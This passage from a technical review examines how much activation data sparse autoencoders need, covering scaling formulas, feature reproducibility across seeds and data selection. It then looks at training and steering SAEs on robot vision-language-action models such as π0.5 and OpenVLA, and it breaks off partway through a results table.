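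The number of tokens can also differ from the number of vectors an SAE trains on. Wang and colleagues trained other SAEs on the average activation over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, so the same billion tokens gave them only about 5 million vectors. Even so, 34.8% of the latents sampled from one of these SAEs represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for a BatchTopK SAE trained on single tokens. The figures below all count vectors from single tokens.

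### What repetition can't supply

Suppose that a feature is present in a random activation vector with probability p. If someone records U independent vectors, the chance that none of them contains the feature is

(1 − p)^U

If a feature occurs once in ten million vectors, a sample of 20 million unique activations has about a 14% chance of missing it. The chance is 61% with 5 million and 1.8% with 40 million. Training on the same 20 million vectors 64 times gives the optimizer 1.28 billion presentations but does not change the 14% chance. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) use this argument in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* to separate coverage, which depends on unique activations, from optimization, which depends on presentations.

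Real activations aren't independent, which usually makes coverage worse. A document about viper venom may mention it 50 times, while most documents never mention it. If a feature with the same overall frequency always occurs in groups of 50, a sample of 20 million activations misses it about 96% of the time.

A feature that is present in the training data may still not get a latent. The 20 million vectors would contain only two examples of it on average, which is very little for learning a direction. The number of latents is also limited. With 16,384 latents and 32 active at a time, the average latent activates on 0.2% of vectors, about 20,000 times as often as this feature occurs. Training a small dictionary will probably produce latents for more common features instead, however much data is used.

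### Where reconstruction stops improving

Koriagin and colleagues tested how many unique activations an SAE needs when the total number of presentations is fixed. They recorded activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B as it processed FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and trained BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 32 active latents. They tried four dictionary sizes and three totals of presentations (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion). For each of the 12 combinations, they tried eight numbers of unique activations, from the full total, used once, down to 1/128 of it, used 128 times, which made 96 runs. They measured explained variance (EV) on a million held-out tokens.

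EV rose quickly with the number of unique activations and then levelled off. With 32k latents and 128 million presentations, it was 0.587 for 1 million unique activations and 0.661 for 128 million. Koriagin and colleagues say an SAE has reached the plateau when its EV is within 0.005 of the best in its series. The table gives the smallest number of unique activations at which an SAE reached the plateau with 1.28 billion presentations.

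| Latents | Best EV | Unique activations needed | Passes through them | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.653 | 20 million | 64 | 152.6 GiB |
| 32k | 0.681 | 40 million | 32 | 305 GiB |
| 64k | 0.703 | 80 million | 16 | 610 GiB |
| 128k | 0.720 | 160 million | 8 | 1.19 TiB |

Each activation consists of 4,096 two-byte numbers, or 8 KiB, so storing all 1.28 billion activations would take 9.54 TiB. An SAE with 16k latents needs only 1/64 of that.

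The number of unique activations needed is proportional to dictionary size, at about 1,250 per latent. Since 32 latents are active on each vector, the average latent has about 40,000 different vectors to learn from in every row of the table. Once there are enough presentations, adding more hardly changes the number of unique activations needed. Dictionaries of 16k, 32k and 64k latents each needed as many at 640 million presentations as at 1.28 billion, so training for twice as long doesn't require collecting twice as much text.

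These thresholds are approximate because each tested number was double the one before. The true threshold for 16k latents could be anywhere between 10 and 20 million.

EV also levelled off in the other settings Koriagin and colleagues tried, all with 32k latents. These included an early and a late layer of the same model and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. At 640 million presentations, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs all needed 40 million unique activations.

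Mathematical text and Python code gave similar results, again with 640 million presentations. For Python, 40 million unique activations gave an EV of 0.712, close enough to the 0.716 of the run without repetition to pass the test. For mathematics, 40 million gave 0.661 against 0.667, which just failed, so mathematics needed 80 million. This twofold difference in the requirement comes from a difference of about 0.003 in how far each fell short of its run without repetition.

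### A formula for repeated activations

Koriagin and colleagues fitted a formula to the 96 runs, adapting earlier work on language models that train repeatedly on a limited amount of text. If N is the number of presentations, the average activation has one first showing and R repeats:

R = N/U − 1

The formula converts U activations with R repeats into an effective number of fresh ones:

N_eff = U × [1 + ρ(1 − e^(−R/ρ))]

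Here ρ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. It depends on the dictionary size D:

ρ = c × D^(−γ)

The predicted EV is then

EV = E∞ − A × D^(−α) − B × N_eff^(−β)

E∞ is the EV that an unlimited dictionary would reach with unlimited data. The next term is the loss from a limited dictionary, and the last is the loss from limited data. The fitted values are E∞ = 0.760, A = 0.328, α = 0.486, B = 0.440, β = 0.477, c = 103.3 and γ = 0.526.

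Koriagin and colleagues don't give the units of D and N. The calculations here assume thousands of latents and millions of activations, because the formula then fits the measurements. For example, with 32k latents and 1 million activations repeated to 128 million, it gives the measured EV of 0.587. If D and N were plain counts, it would give about 0.76, higher than the EV of any of the 96 runs.

Suppose someone trains 32k latents on 40 million unique activations until the total reaches 1.28 billion:

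1. R = 1,280/40 − 1 = 31.
2. ρ = 103.3 × 32^(−0.526) ≈ 16.69.
3. N_eff = 40 × [1 + 16.69 × (1 − e^(−31/16.69))] ≈ 603 million.
4. EV ≈ 0.760 − 0.061 − 0.021 = 0.678.

Without repetition, N_eff would be the full 1.28 billion and the predicted EV about 0.685. Repetition therefore cuts N_eff by more than half but lowers EV by only about 0.006. The loss from limited data was already small, and the loss from the limited dictionary is about three times as large. The plateau is therefore partly due to how little a dictionary of this size gains from more data, and it doesn't show that repeated activations are as good as fresh ones.

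Under the formula, N_eff also can't exceed U × (1 + ρ), however long training continues. This limit is about 25 times U for 16k latents, 18 times for 32k and 9 times for 128k. For an SAE with 32k latents, repeating five million activations could therefore never help more than training on about 88 million fresh ones.

The formula's typical error is 0.0048, almost as large as the 0.005 tolerance that defines the plateau, so it can't locate the plateau precisely. In the example above, it puts 40 million activations slightly outside the tolerance and gives 80 million as the size needed, although 40 million passed in the actual runs. Its answer was one step too high in six of the 12 combinations and matched the measurements in the other six. When Koriagin and colleagues fitted it only to the smallest and largest totals, it predicted the 640 million runs well. When they fitted it to the three smaller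 dictionaries, it predicted the largest well at 1.28 billion presentations but less accurately at lower totals. For a new model, the formula is a reasonable way to choose which sizes to test first.

### What a plateau in EV can hide

The size of the saving depends on the tolerance. At 640 million presentations, halving the tolerance to 0.0025 doubled the unique activations needed for 16k, 32k and 128k latents. Koriagin and colleagues trained only one SAE for each setting, so they couldn't measure how much EV varies between identical runs. Their full grid covers one layer of one model at one level of sparsity, and they didn't test inputs other than text and code.

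A more serious problem is that rare features hardly affect EV. Suppose a feature occurs once in ten million vectors and accounts for 20% of the variance in the vectors that contain it. Missing it lowers EV by 0.00000002. An SAE could miss 250,000 such features and still be within 0.005 of the best EV. If someone wants to steer with a concept that rarely comes up in the training text, a plateau in EV is almost no evidence that the SAE has learned it.

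Koriagin and colleagues also ran 24 of their SAEs through SAEBench, a set of standard tests. More unique activations made little difference to how well single latents predicted labelled concepts. In the SAEs with 32k and 64k latents, scores for automatic descriptions improved slightly beyond the EV plateau, while absorption got worse as the number of unique activations grew. None of the scores dropped sharply at the recommended sizes, but no single amount of data was best for all of them.

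### Similar scores with different features

An SAE trained on less data might reconstruct activations just as well as one trained on more, but learn different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. They trained four types of SAE: ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, a version of BatchTopK with smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. They ran FineWeb through each model and kept 5, 25, 50 or 500 million of the activations (1%, 5%, 10% or all of them).

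Reconstruction with 5 million activations was already close to that of the reference trained on 500 million. One measure was the scale that Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4, on which 1 means that the reconstructions don't harm the model's predictions and 0 means that they do as much harm as zeroing the activations. A BatchTopK SAE with 16k latents and 80 active at a time, trained on Gemma-2-2B, scored 0.979 with 5 million activations, 0.985 with 25 million and 0.987 with 500 million. The SAE trained on 5 million therefore still did about 60% more harm than the one trained on 500 million (2.1% of the harm from zeroing, compared with 1.3%).

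The tests closest to steering showed little benefit from more data. In one, researchers switch off a few latents to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. The same SAE scored 0.352 with 5 million activations and 0.354 with 500 million. In another, they change one attribute of something the model knows about while trying to preserve the others, and the corresponding scores were 0.555 and 0.573. Other SAEs showed no consistent trend as data increased. These results are encouraging for steering with limited data, although switching off latents in a language model is quite different from making a robot move more slowly.

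Absorption again tended to increase with data. In a BatchTopK SAE with 65k latents, the average absorption score rose from about 0.10 with 5 million activations to 0.25 with 500 million. One possible reason is that more data helps the SAE learn specific latents, such as one for "short", which can then absorb part of a general one.

To compare the latents themselves, Ghosh and colleagues used a method from Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). It pairs each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairs that maximize total similarity. It does this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. Two latents are counterparts if they are paired both times. They are a strict match if they also have a cosine similarity above 0.7 (an angle of less than about 46 degrees) in both their encoder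 and decoder directions.

The table compares SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B with the 500 million reference.

| Unique activations | BatchTopK counterparts | BatchTopK strict matches | ReLU counterparts | ReLU strict matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

So a BatchTopK SAE that reconstructs almost as well as the reference shares few of its features. The high counterpart rates do little to change this conclusion, because a latent and its counterpart can respond to different things. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a latent for medical topics whose counterpart in the reference SAE responds to mathematical expressions and code. In one pair with a similarity above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

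The match rates are still rising at 50 million, well past the roughly 20 million at which 16k latents reached their EV plateau in the other study. This comparison is rough because the settings differ. But Koriagin and colleagues didn't check whether their SAEs learned the same features with and without repetition, and similar EV doesn't show that they did.

### How long the small runs trained

Ghosh and colleagues state that every budget in these experiments had the same number of optimization steps and that training used each selected activation only once. Both can't be true with their batch size of 2,048, because five million activations fill about 2,441 batches, while 500 million fill about 244,141.

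If the SAEs used each activation once, the SAE with the smallest budget got 1% of the data and 1% of the training steps. Its training would have ended before the sparsity penalty reached full strength, since Ghosh and colleagues report increasing the penalty over the first 5,000 steps. If all the SAEs trained for the same number of steps, the one with the smallest budget must have used each activation about 100 times.

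Their results suggest that the small runs weren't that short, at least for ReLU SAEs. SAEs with 16k latents and a penalty of 0.06 averaged 83 active latents after training on 5 million activations and 84 after 500 million. A run that stopped after 2,441 steps would have reached a penalty of only about 0.03, and SAEs trained with that penalty had about 270 active latents. Either the small runs repeated their activations, or the penalty increased over a shorter period than reported.

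Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs agree more with each other when they train for longer, so without the number of training steps, we can't tell how much of the rise from 2.2% to 28.9% came from more unique activations and how much from longer training.

### Different seeds, different features

Even SAEs trained on identical data differ. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed for the initial weights. By the strict test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131k latents, trained on a feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

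These numbers make the 28.9% at 50 million activations look less bad, since some of the mismatch would probably remain even with unlimited data. To measure how much, Ghosh and colleagues would have to train a second reference SAE on 500 million activations with a different seed. If the two reference SAEs shared 35% of their latents, 50 million activations would be almost enough, but at 80% they would be far too few.

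Ghosh and colleagues may also have started their SAEs from the same seed, which would raise the match rates. In two of the three example pairs they publish, the latent has the same index in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely among thousands of latents unless both SAEs began with the same weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about earlier work that matched SAEs from neighbouring layers, all trained from the same seed.

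Ghosh and colleagues' theory also shows why more data may not be enough. They prove that an SAE trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it will end up with the same features as the data grows, but only under several conditions. Two of these are that training finds the best possible dictionary and that all equally good dictionaries contain the same features. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that real SAEs violate at least one of these two conditions.

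Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with different seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2 to see which features change. Each SAE had 16,384 latents. They counted a latent in one SAE as matched in another if the two decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs. Most latents reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group in almost none.

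That is much more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but the test was easier because it ignored the encoder directions. The models and dictionary sizes also differed, and Paulo and Belrose report less agreement between larger dictionaries.

The unstable latents activated on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often represented fragments of words. Removing them harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their lower frequency. So the latents that matter most for reconstruction and prediction are fairly reproducible. This helps less when someone is looking for an unusual concept, which is more likely to have an unstable latent.

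Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents lie in similar regions of activation space from one seed to the next, even though their individual directions change, so they aren't simply noise either. For example, one SAE might have four latents along the axes of a four-dimensional space, while another might have latents along (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Every direction in one set has a cosine similarity of ½ or −½ with every direction in the other, so none of them match, but both sets span the same space.

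A latent can be useful for steering even if no other SAE contains it, as long as adding its direction makes the model do what someone wants. Paulo and Belrose found that many latents unique to one SAE have clear meanings, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. When they trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the others. A missing concept therefore isn't always a sign of too little data, and training another SAE on the same activations may find it.

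### Random or diverse activations

Someone who can keep only 1% of the activations can choose them at random or choose varied ones. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen.

Random selection gave better reconstruction than diverse selection. For the BatchTopK SAE with 16k latents described above, 5 million random activations scored 0.979 and 5 million diverse ones 0.951. Random selection also generally did better in the tests that change the model's behaviour, scoring 0.352 against 0.243 in the test with the misleading cue. Diverse selection gave better automatic descriptions in 79% of comparisons, though the differences were often small.

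One reason is that the farthest points tend to be unusually long vectors. In Gemma-2-2B, the 5 million diverse activations were 28.8% longer on average than the full set, while the random ones matched the full set's average length. An SAE trained on the diverse activations is therefore fitted to activations that rarely occur in ordinary use.

Diverse selection also produced sparser SAEs. On ordinary text, the SAE trained on diverse activations had 51 active latents on average, compared with 80 for the one trained on random activations. Fewer active latents usually mean worse reconstruction and better descriptions, which is the pattern Ghosh and colleagues found, so some of the effect may come from sparsity and not from the variety of the data. On this evidence, random selection is the safer choice for steering.

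### What the training costs

Repeating activations saves less computing time than storage. Training has two costs: running the original model to record an activation, and updating the SAE with it. Repetition reduces only the cost of recording, and only if someone stores the activations. Koriagin and colleagues give the ratio between the cost of using fresh activations throughout and the cost of repeating stored ones as

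N(C_gen + C_SAE) / (U × C_gen + N × C_SAE)

where C_gen is the cost of recording one activation and C_SAE is the cost of training on it once. Suppose that recording costs five times as much as training. With 40 million unique activations and 1.28 billion presentations, repetition then makes the whole process about 5.2 times cheaper, although it reduces storage by a factor of 32. If the two costs are equal, the saving is only about 1.9 times. These are theoretical figures, since Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure running times.

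Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Teach the Way It Thinks*, trained an SAE on layer 27 of Qwen3-1.7B. Training took about 29 hours on four A100s (Nvidia data-centre processors), or 116 A100-hours. They used 80 GB of text from Wikipedia and educational web pages. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 20 billion tokens, around 16 times the largest number of presentations in Koriagin and colleagues' grid. Less data might have been enough, although their dictionary was also large, with 64 latents for every dimension of the activations.

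The GPU time needed to train an SAE can differ a lot even between similar models. Jing and colleagues needed 352 A100-hours to train a second SAE, on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with the same text and the same number of latents per dimension as the first. They treat the training of both SAEs as a one-time requirement, since anyone can reuse them.

### Setting a budget

The right number of unique activations depends on what the SAE is for. The starting points in the table are based on the experiments above, so they apply most directly to language models processing ordinary text.

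| Purpose | Unique activations to start with | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with a common concept | 5 to 20 million for 16k latents | Steer with the latent and measure the behaviour |
| Accurate reconstruction | About 1,250 per latent | Double the number and see whether EV still rises |
| Finding a rare concept | About 100/p, where p is the concept's frequency | Test the latents on labelled examples |
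| Claims about individual latents | As many as practical, and more than EV requires | Train with several seeds and keep the latents that reappear |

The 100 in the third row is a judgement, not an experimental result. The SAE's training data should contain about 100 occurrences of a rare concept, so a concept that occurs once in a million tokens would need 100 million activations. Using text that mentions the concept more often reduces this number proportionally. The dictionary must also be large enough to include a latent for the concept.

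The number of presentations is a separate choice, and larger dictionaries need more. When Koriagin and colleagues doubled the number from 640 million to 1.28 billion, the best EV rose by less than 0.001 for 16k latents but by about 0.009 for 128k. With a small dictionary, it's therefore reasonable to stop early and use the remaining time to train a second seed.

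## Which data to train on, and the case of robot policies

Häon and colleagues' second objection was that even a large enough set of activations can be the wrong set. They feared that robot datasets would miss concepts a VLA had kept from its pre-training. Experiments confirm that the dataset matters, but this doesn't necessarily rule out SAEs for robots, because data other than robot datasets can also be run through the model.

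### How the training data shapes the features

If a concept never comes up in the recorded inputs, recording more inputs of the same kind won't help. For instance, a VLA may still represent "fragile" from its web training, but an SAE trained on recordings of a robot moving plastic bowls won't learn a latent for it.

The data can also be too uniform. If the bowl is on the left in every recording, the features for "bowl" and "on the left" always occur together, and the same sparsity pressure that causes absorption favours merging them into one latent. Steering with this latent pushes the robot both towards bowls and towards the left. Adding recordings with the bowl in other places would favour separate latents.

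Grant and colleagues argue that this happens in robot models. An object and its position in the training data vary together in every learned feature, so steering one feature can't show whether the robot responds to the object or to the place. They therefore recorded activations from π0.5's action expert during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. In simulation, the arm followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. In tests on a physical arm, they also moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm, and the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials. More varied SAE data would help only if the model represents the object and the place separately, which the action expert may not do.

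For models that process images, the mix of text and images matters too. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on LLaVA-NeXT, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. Citing a finding by Kissane and colleagues that the features an SAE learns depend heavily on its dataset, they used ShareGPT4V, a collection of 1.2 million captioned images, and shuffled image and text tokens together. They trained one SAE on each of five layers, with about 32,000 latents and 1.5 billion tokens.

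On held-out captions, replacing the model's activations with SAE reconstructions did about as little harm as in comparable work on text models. On multiple-choice questions about images, the model lost little accuracy when only the activations at image tokens were replaced. When activations at all tokens were replaced, accuracy fell almost to chance and the answers became incoherent. Rajaram and colleagues think the cause was a mismatch in the data, since captions with simple instructions look very different from exam questions. The SAEs also used an average of only five latents per token, which may have been too few to represent complex text. Either way, a good score on data like the training data was little help in predicting how the SAE would do on another task.

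Grant and colleagues found an even larger drop in X-VLA, a robot model with about a billion parameters. At the first layer, an SAE trained on its activations in LIBERO had an EV of 0.99 on LIBERO but 0.34 on tasks with a different simulated robot, the WidowX. By the middle layers, the EV on the WidowX tasks was zero or below, no better than guessing the average. The learned prompts changed along with the images, because X-VLA uses a different set of prompts for each data source. But someone who moves a robot model to a new robot would face the same combination of changes.

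### When an existing SAE will do

Using a published SAE requires no training data if the SAE was trained on the model being studied. Public collections include Llama Scope, for Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2. However, an SAE's directions are specific to one layer of one model, even if another model's vectors have the same length. OpenVLA is built on Llama 2, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, as do those of Llama 3.1 8B. A Llama Scope SAE would therefore run on OpenVLA's activations without an error, but there is no reason to expect its latents to mean the same things there, because the two models learned their directions separately.

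An SAE is more likely to fit a fine-tuned version of the model it was trained on. Khan and colleagues relied on this when they steered a VLA with an SAE trained on the ordinary language model inside it. Grant and colleagues provide some evidence about how far fine-tuning moves activations. They gave the same images to OpenVLA and its continuous-output version, OpenVLA-OFT, and compared average activations at each layer. The cosine similarity was above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15, fell gradually to 0.980 by layer 28, and was between 0.917 and 0.938 in the last layer. Versions of OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned on different sets of tasks were closer to one another, with similarities of at least 0.973 even in the last layer.

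These numbers suggest that early and middle layers are better for reusing an SAE, but they may overstate the fit. Averages can hide changes in individual features, especially if all the vectors share a large constant component. For example, the vectors (100, 5) and (100, −5) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, even though their second coordinates have opposite signs, and that coordinate could be the one that matters for steering.

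A safer approach is to test the SAE on the fine-tuned model itself:

1. Record activations on the inputs the model will meet in use, and compare the SAE's EV on them with its EV on the original model.
2. Replace the activations with reconstructions while the model does its task, and measure how often it still succeeds.
3. Check whether the latent of interest still activates on labelled examples of its concept and stays inactive on others.
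4. If no latent matches the concept, average the activations for examples with and without it, take the difference, and see whether a few decoder directions can rebuild that vector.

Rajaram and colleagues applied the last test to classes of images, such as "pizza". About 20 latents reproduced most of the steering effect of the full difference vector, and a dictionary of neurons approximated the vectors less well. So an SAE can represent a concept through several latents even if no single latent corresponds to it.

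An SAE trained only on text also needs a separate check at image tokens. Rajaram and colleagues tried to change what LLaVA-NeXT recognized in images by adding word-derived directions at those tokens. Directions from the model's output matrix and from its activations on text both worked no better than random ones. They found that image and text representations are quite separate, though less so in deeper layers. However, they cite work on Claude in which an SAE trained only on text had a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that also responded to images of it. Whether text-derived directions carry over to images probably depends on the model, the layer and the concept.

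### What the robot studies recorded

If no existing SAE fits, someone has to record activations from the robot model to train a new one. Grant and colleagues did this for five VLAs and trained over 520 SAEs, covering different layers, parts of the models and ways of processing tokens. Each SAE trained on 500,000 unique activations, from about 10,000 forward passes with 50 action tokens each. Training went through them 100 times, or 50 million presentations.

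These training sets are small compared with those for text models. In π0.5's action expert, an SAE with eight latents per dimension has 8,192 latents, which leaves about 61 unique activations per latent. In OpenVLA-OFT, the same ratio gives 32,768 latents and only 15 activations per latent. On web text, Koriagin and colleagues needed about 1,250 activations per latent before explained variance levelled off.

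The comparison between robot and text activations is loose. A suite of ten simulated tasks contains far fewer concepts than the web, so an SAE has less to learn. But 500,000 robot activations also contain less variety than 500,000 tokens from unrelated web pages, because the 50 vectors from one forward pass all come from the same camera images and the next pass processes almost the same scene. Grant and colleagues also recorded mainly action tokens, whereas the text studies recorded every token.

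They did test smaller training sets in π0.5, on one LIBERO suite, using SAEs trained on 25%, 50% and 100% of the recorded activations. With the SAE reconstructions in place, the robot completed 78% to 92% of its attempts, compared with 96% without an SAE. A quarter of the data was therefore enough to preserve most of the behaviour on ten familiar tasks. Preserving that behaviour is much easier than learning a latent for a rare concept.

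Jin and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each LIBERO suite and layer, using 50 rollouts of each of the suite's ten tasks. OpenVLA produces seven action tokens per step, so if an average rollout lasts 200 steps, 500 rollouts give about 700,000 vectors. Most of their OpenVLA SAEs trained on 600 million vectors, counting repeats, so they would have processed each vector more than 850 times.

In the middle of OpenVLA, only about 1,000 of the 32,768 latents (3.1%) were alive, yet EV was 0.999. The data may have been too narrow to need the other latents, although problems in training can also kill latents. The SAEs for π0.5 were much smaller, with only one latent per dimension. In layer 5 of its action expert, about 150 of the 1,024 latents (14.8%) were alive, and an average of 64 were active on each vector. That is over 40% of the live latents, so the SAE hardly represents each activation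 with a few concepts.

The largest of these datasets comes from *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), which studies a VLA called MolmoAct2. The researchers recorded about 52 million activations from 45,344 episodes, keeping every image, text and robot-state token separate. They estimate that this was about 100 times the next largest set, from Swann and colleagues, who had averaged all the tokens at each step into one vector. With an average of about 1,150 activations per episode, the data covers many more situations than 500 rollouts of ten tasks, although neighbouring activations are still similar.

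### What averaging over tokens destroys

Averaging tokens shrinks the dataset and reduces the compute needed for training, but it can discard information the robot needs. π0.5 generates 50 future actions at a time. If the vector for one action contains a value of +1 for closing the gripper and the vector for another contains −1 for opening it, their average is 0. An SAE may reconstruct that average perfectly, but writing it back to both positions removes both the signal to close the gripper and the signal to open it.

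Grant and colleagues compared SAEs that process each token separately with ones that process the average over tokens. They replaced the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions, one layer at a time, and measured how often the robot completed its LIBERO tasks. The table gives averages over layers and suites.

| Model | No SAE | SAE on separate tokens | SAE on averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
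| π0.5, action expert | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA, action expert | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5, action module | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Averaging made π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT almost useless, although the π0.5 SAEs had an explained variance above 0.95. The other three models still worked with averaging, and X-VLA performed better. Grant and colleagues conclude that some architectures store different information at each action token, while others store mostly the same information at every token.

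How the reconstruction is written back may explain part of the difference. In a few separate tests, replacing activations with averaged reconstructions left X-VLA with 3.3% success and GR00T with 2.0%. When the researchers kept the original activations and added only the SAE's change to them, success rose to 100% and 82%. They report that the table's averages also come from replacement, but GR00T's average of 82.6% is too high to include many layers with 2% success. Averaging tokens in GR00T or X-VLA based on the table alone would be risky.

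An SAE can also lose the information needed for steering even when it preserves ordinary performance. Grant and colleagues gave X-VLA a meaningless instruction, then steered it by adding to its activations the difference between those under the real instruction and those under the meaningless one. With an SAE trained on separate tokens, the robot completed the intended task in 54 of 90 episodes, about as often as without an SAE. With an SAE trained on averaged tokens and an averaged difference, it succeeded in only 2.

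In the vision-language backbone of π0.5, averaging at layers up to 13 ruined performance, but averaging at layers 14 to 17 left 60% to 85% success. Grant and colleagues suggest that the late layers hold information about the goal and scene that doesn't depend on position. Jin and colleagues point to another possible reason. The action expert reads the backbone layer by layer, so a change late in the backbone reaches only a few of the expert's layers, and a change after the last backbone layer reaches none. An SAE could therefore lose important information in the late layers without affecting the robot.

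Processing tokens separately isn't always enough either. In π0.5, Grant and colleagues varied the number of active latents in two layers of the action expert. The robot succeeded in 109 of 240 episodes (45%) with 32 active latents and in 205 (85%) with 128, which is about the same as without an SAE. They also found that training SAEs to give neighbouring time steps similar latent activations lowered success in all five models compared with ordinary SAEs on separate tokens, probably because it removed differences between the phases of a movement.

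Models that output discrete action tokens are the most fragile. Jin and colleagues found that replacing OpenVLA's activations with reconstructions in the first layer or either of two later ones reduced the success rate from 68% to almost zero. Replacing them in the last layer reduced it to 34.8%. EV was at least 0.91 in all four layers. Even a small error can shift one of OpenVLA's seven action tokens to another bin. If each token had a 95% chance of staying the same, all seven would stay the same only 70% of the time. Many of these shifts are harmless, but they affect the following tokens and the robot's next position. In the failed rollouts, OpenVLA typically output movements close to zero and then stayed stuck because the camera kept showing the same scene.

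π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, kept at least 95% success in every layer that Jin and colleagues tested. This is better than the 81.3% that Grant and colleagues report for its action expert, but the two studies used different dictionary sizes, training lengths and selections of layers.

### What changing the features did

To avoid these reconstruction errors, both studies steered by adding only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions to the original activation. This preserves the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture.

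Grant and colleagues used labelled tasks to find features for 79 concepts, covering motions, objects and positions, and then removed the features one at a time. Removal had no effect on success in 92% of the combinations of concept and task in OpenVLA-OFT, 82% in X-VLA, 59% in GR00T, 54% in π0.5 and 28% in SmolVLA. They interpret the lack of effect as a sign that several features represent the same concept. But at most layers of π0.5's action expert and GR00T's action module, at least 40% of removals lowered success by 50 percentage points or more, whereas steering requires an effect between none and complete failure.

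A feature's label also didn't reliably show what the robot needed it for. In one π0.5 test, removing a feature chosen for its association with a concept left the success rate at 93%, while removing one chosen for its correlation with the arm's movements lowered the rate by 14 percentage points.

The clearest success came from the vision-language backbone. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with filler words, and the robot then completed the intended task, out of ten possible tasks, in 12 of 150 episodes. Adding a direction for the missing instruction at layer 5 raised this to 74 episodes. A version of the direction built from 32 SAE features raised it to 64, so a small set of features reproduced most of the effect. However, they calculated the direction from runs of the same task in the same scene, so the result shows that features can select a task the robot already knows,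 not that they can create a new one.

Jin and colleagues instead divided recorded movements into events, such as approaching or releasing an object, and ranked features by how sharply their activations changed at those moments. This method doesn't require a word that describes the feature. In OpenVLA's last layer, setting one of the top five features to zero lowered success from 68% to 48.8% on average. Zeroing random features had no such effect, and zeroing the top features ranked by average activation lowered success by only about 4 points.

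In π0.5, the effect of setting a feature to zero depended mainly on which part of the model it was in. Zeroing single backbone features lowered average success by less than 3 points, while zeroing top-ranked features in the action expert usually made the robot fail every time. Some of those action-expert features are highly active throughout a task, and removing one may only take away a constant that later layers depend on, so the failures don't show that the feature represents an action such as grasping.

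Two further tests support this caution. Jin and colleagues suppressed features on the tasks used to choose them and on other tasks, and success fell by similar amounts in both. They also compared partial suppression of a π0.5 feature with equally large changes along directions found without an SAE. Suppressing the SAE feature lowered success from 99% to 77%, while a change along a random direction lowered it to 89%. A direction from principal component analysis, a standard and much simpler method that finds the directions of greatest variation, lowered it to 79.5%, nearly as much as the SAE feature.

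Amplifying features produced more useful changes. When Jin and colleagues multiplied one action-expert feature by 1.5, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average and still succeeded in all 30 trials. In another task, a different feature raised the bowl by 7.2 cm, with 20 successes out of 20. But they had picked the first feature at random, so the result doesn't show how to find similar features by label or ranking. In a follow-up with other SAEs, a selected feature raised the bowl by only 0.9 cm, and a feature for lifting a milk carton did no better than a random one. Amplifying the bowl feature didn't make the robot lift the bowl any higher when it was given an unrelated instruction.

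They also trained SAEs on runs of the real chip-approaching robot they had used to test value vectors. Suppressing features in the last layer of the action expert made the arm stop farther from the requested colour, but didn't reliably control which colour it approached. They restricted the strengths they tried because a bad setting could cause large, dangerous movements.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* examines whether part of the problem is the SAE's assumption that each feature is a single direction. A gripper's position, for example, varies along three dimensions. An SAE tends to cover this range with many latents, each for a small region, and nothing in the SAE connects them. The study instead uses blocks of latents that switch on and off together. A block of three can represent the gripper's position, and the size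 of the block's combined activation shows how strongly the feature is present.

The researchers placed two objects at opposite ends of a table, told MolmoAct2 to pick up one, and searched for the smallest set of features that would redirect its first planned movement to the other. They then tested the sets they found on 52 new combinations of scene and instruction. Recovery is the effect of changing only those features, as a share of the effect of replacing the whole activation.

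| What they edited | Blocks used | Recovery with blocks | SAE latents used | Recovery with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The noun in the instruction, layer 3 | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
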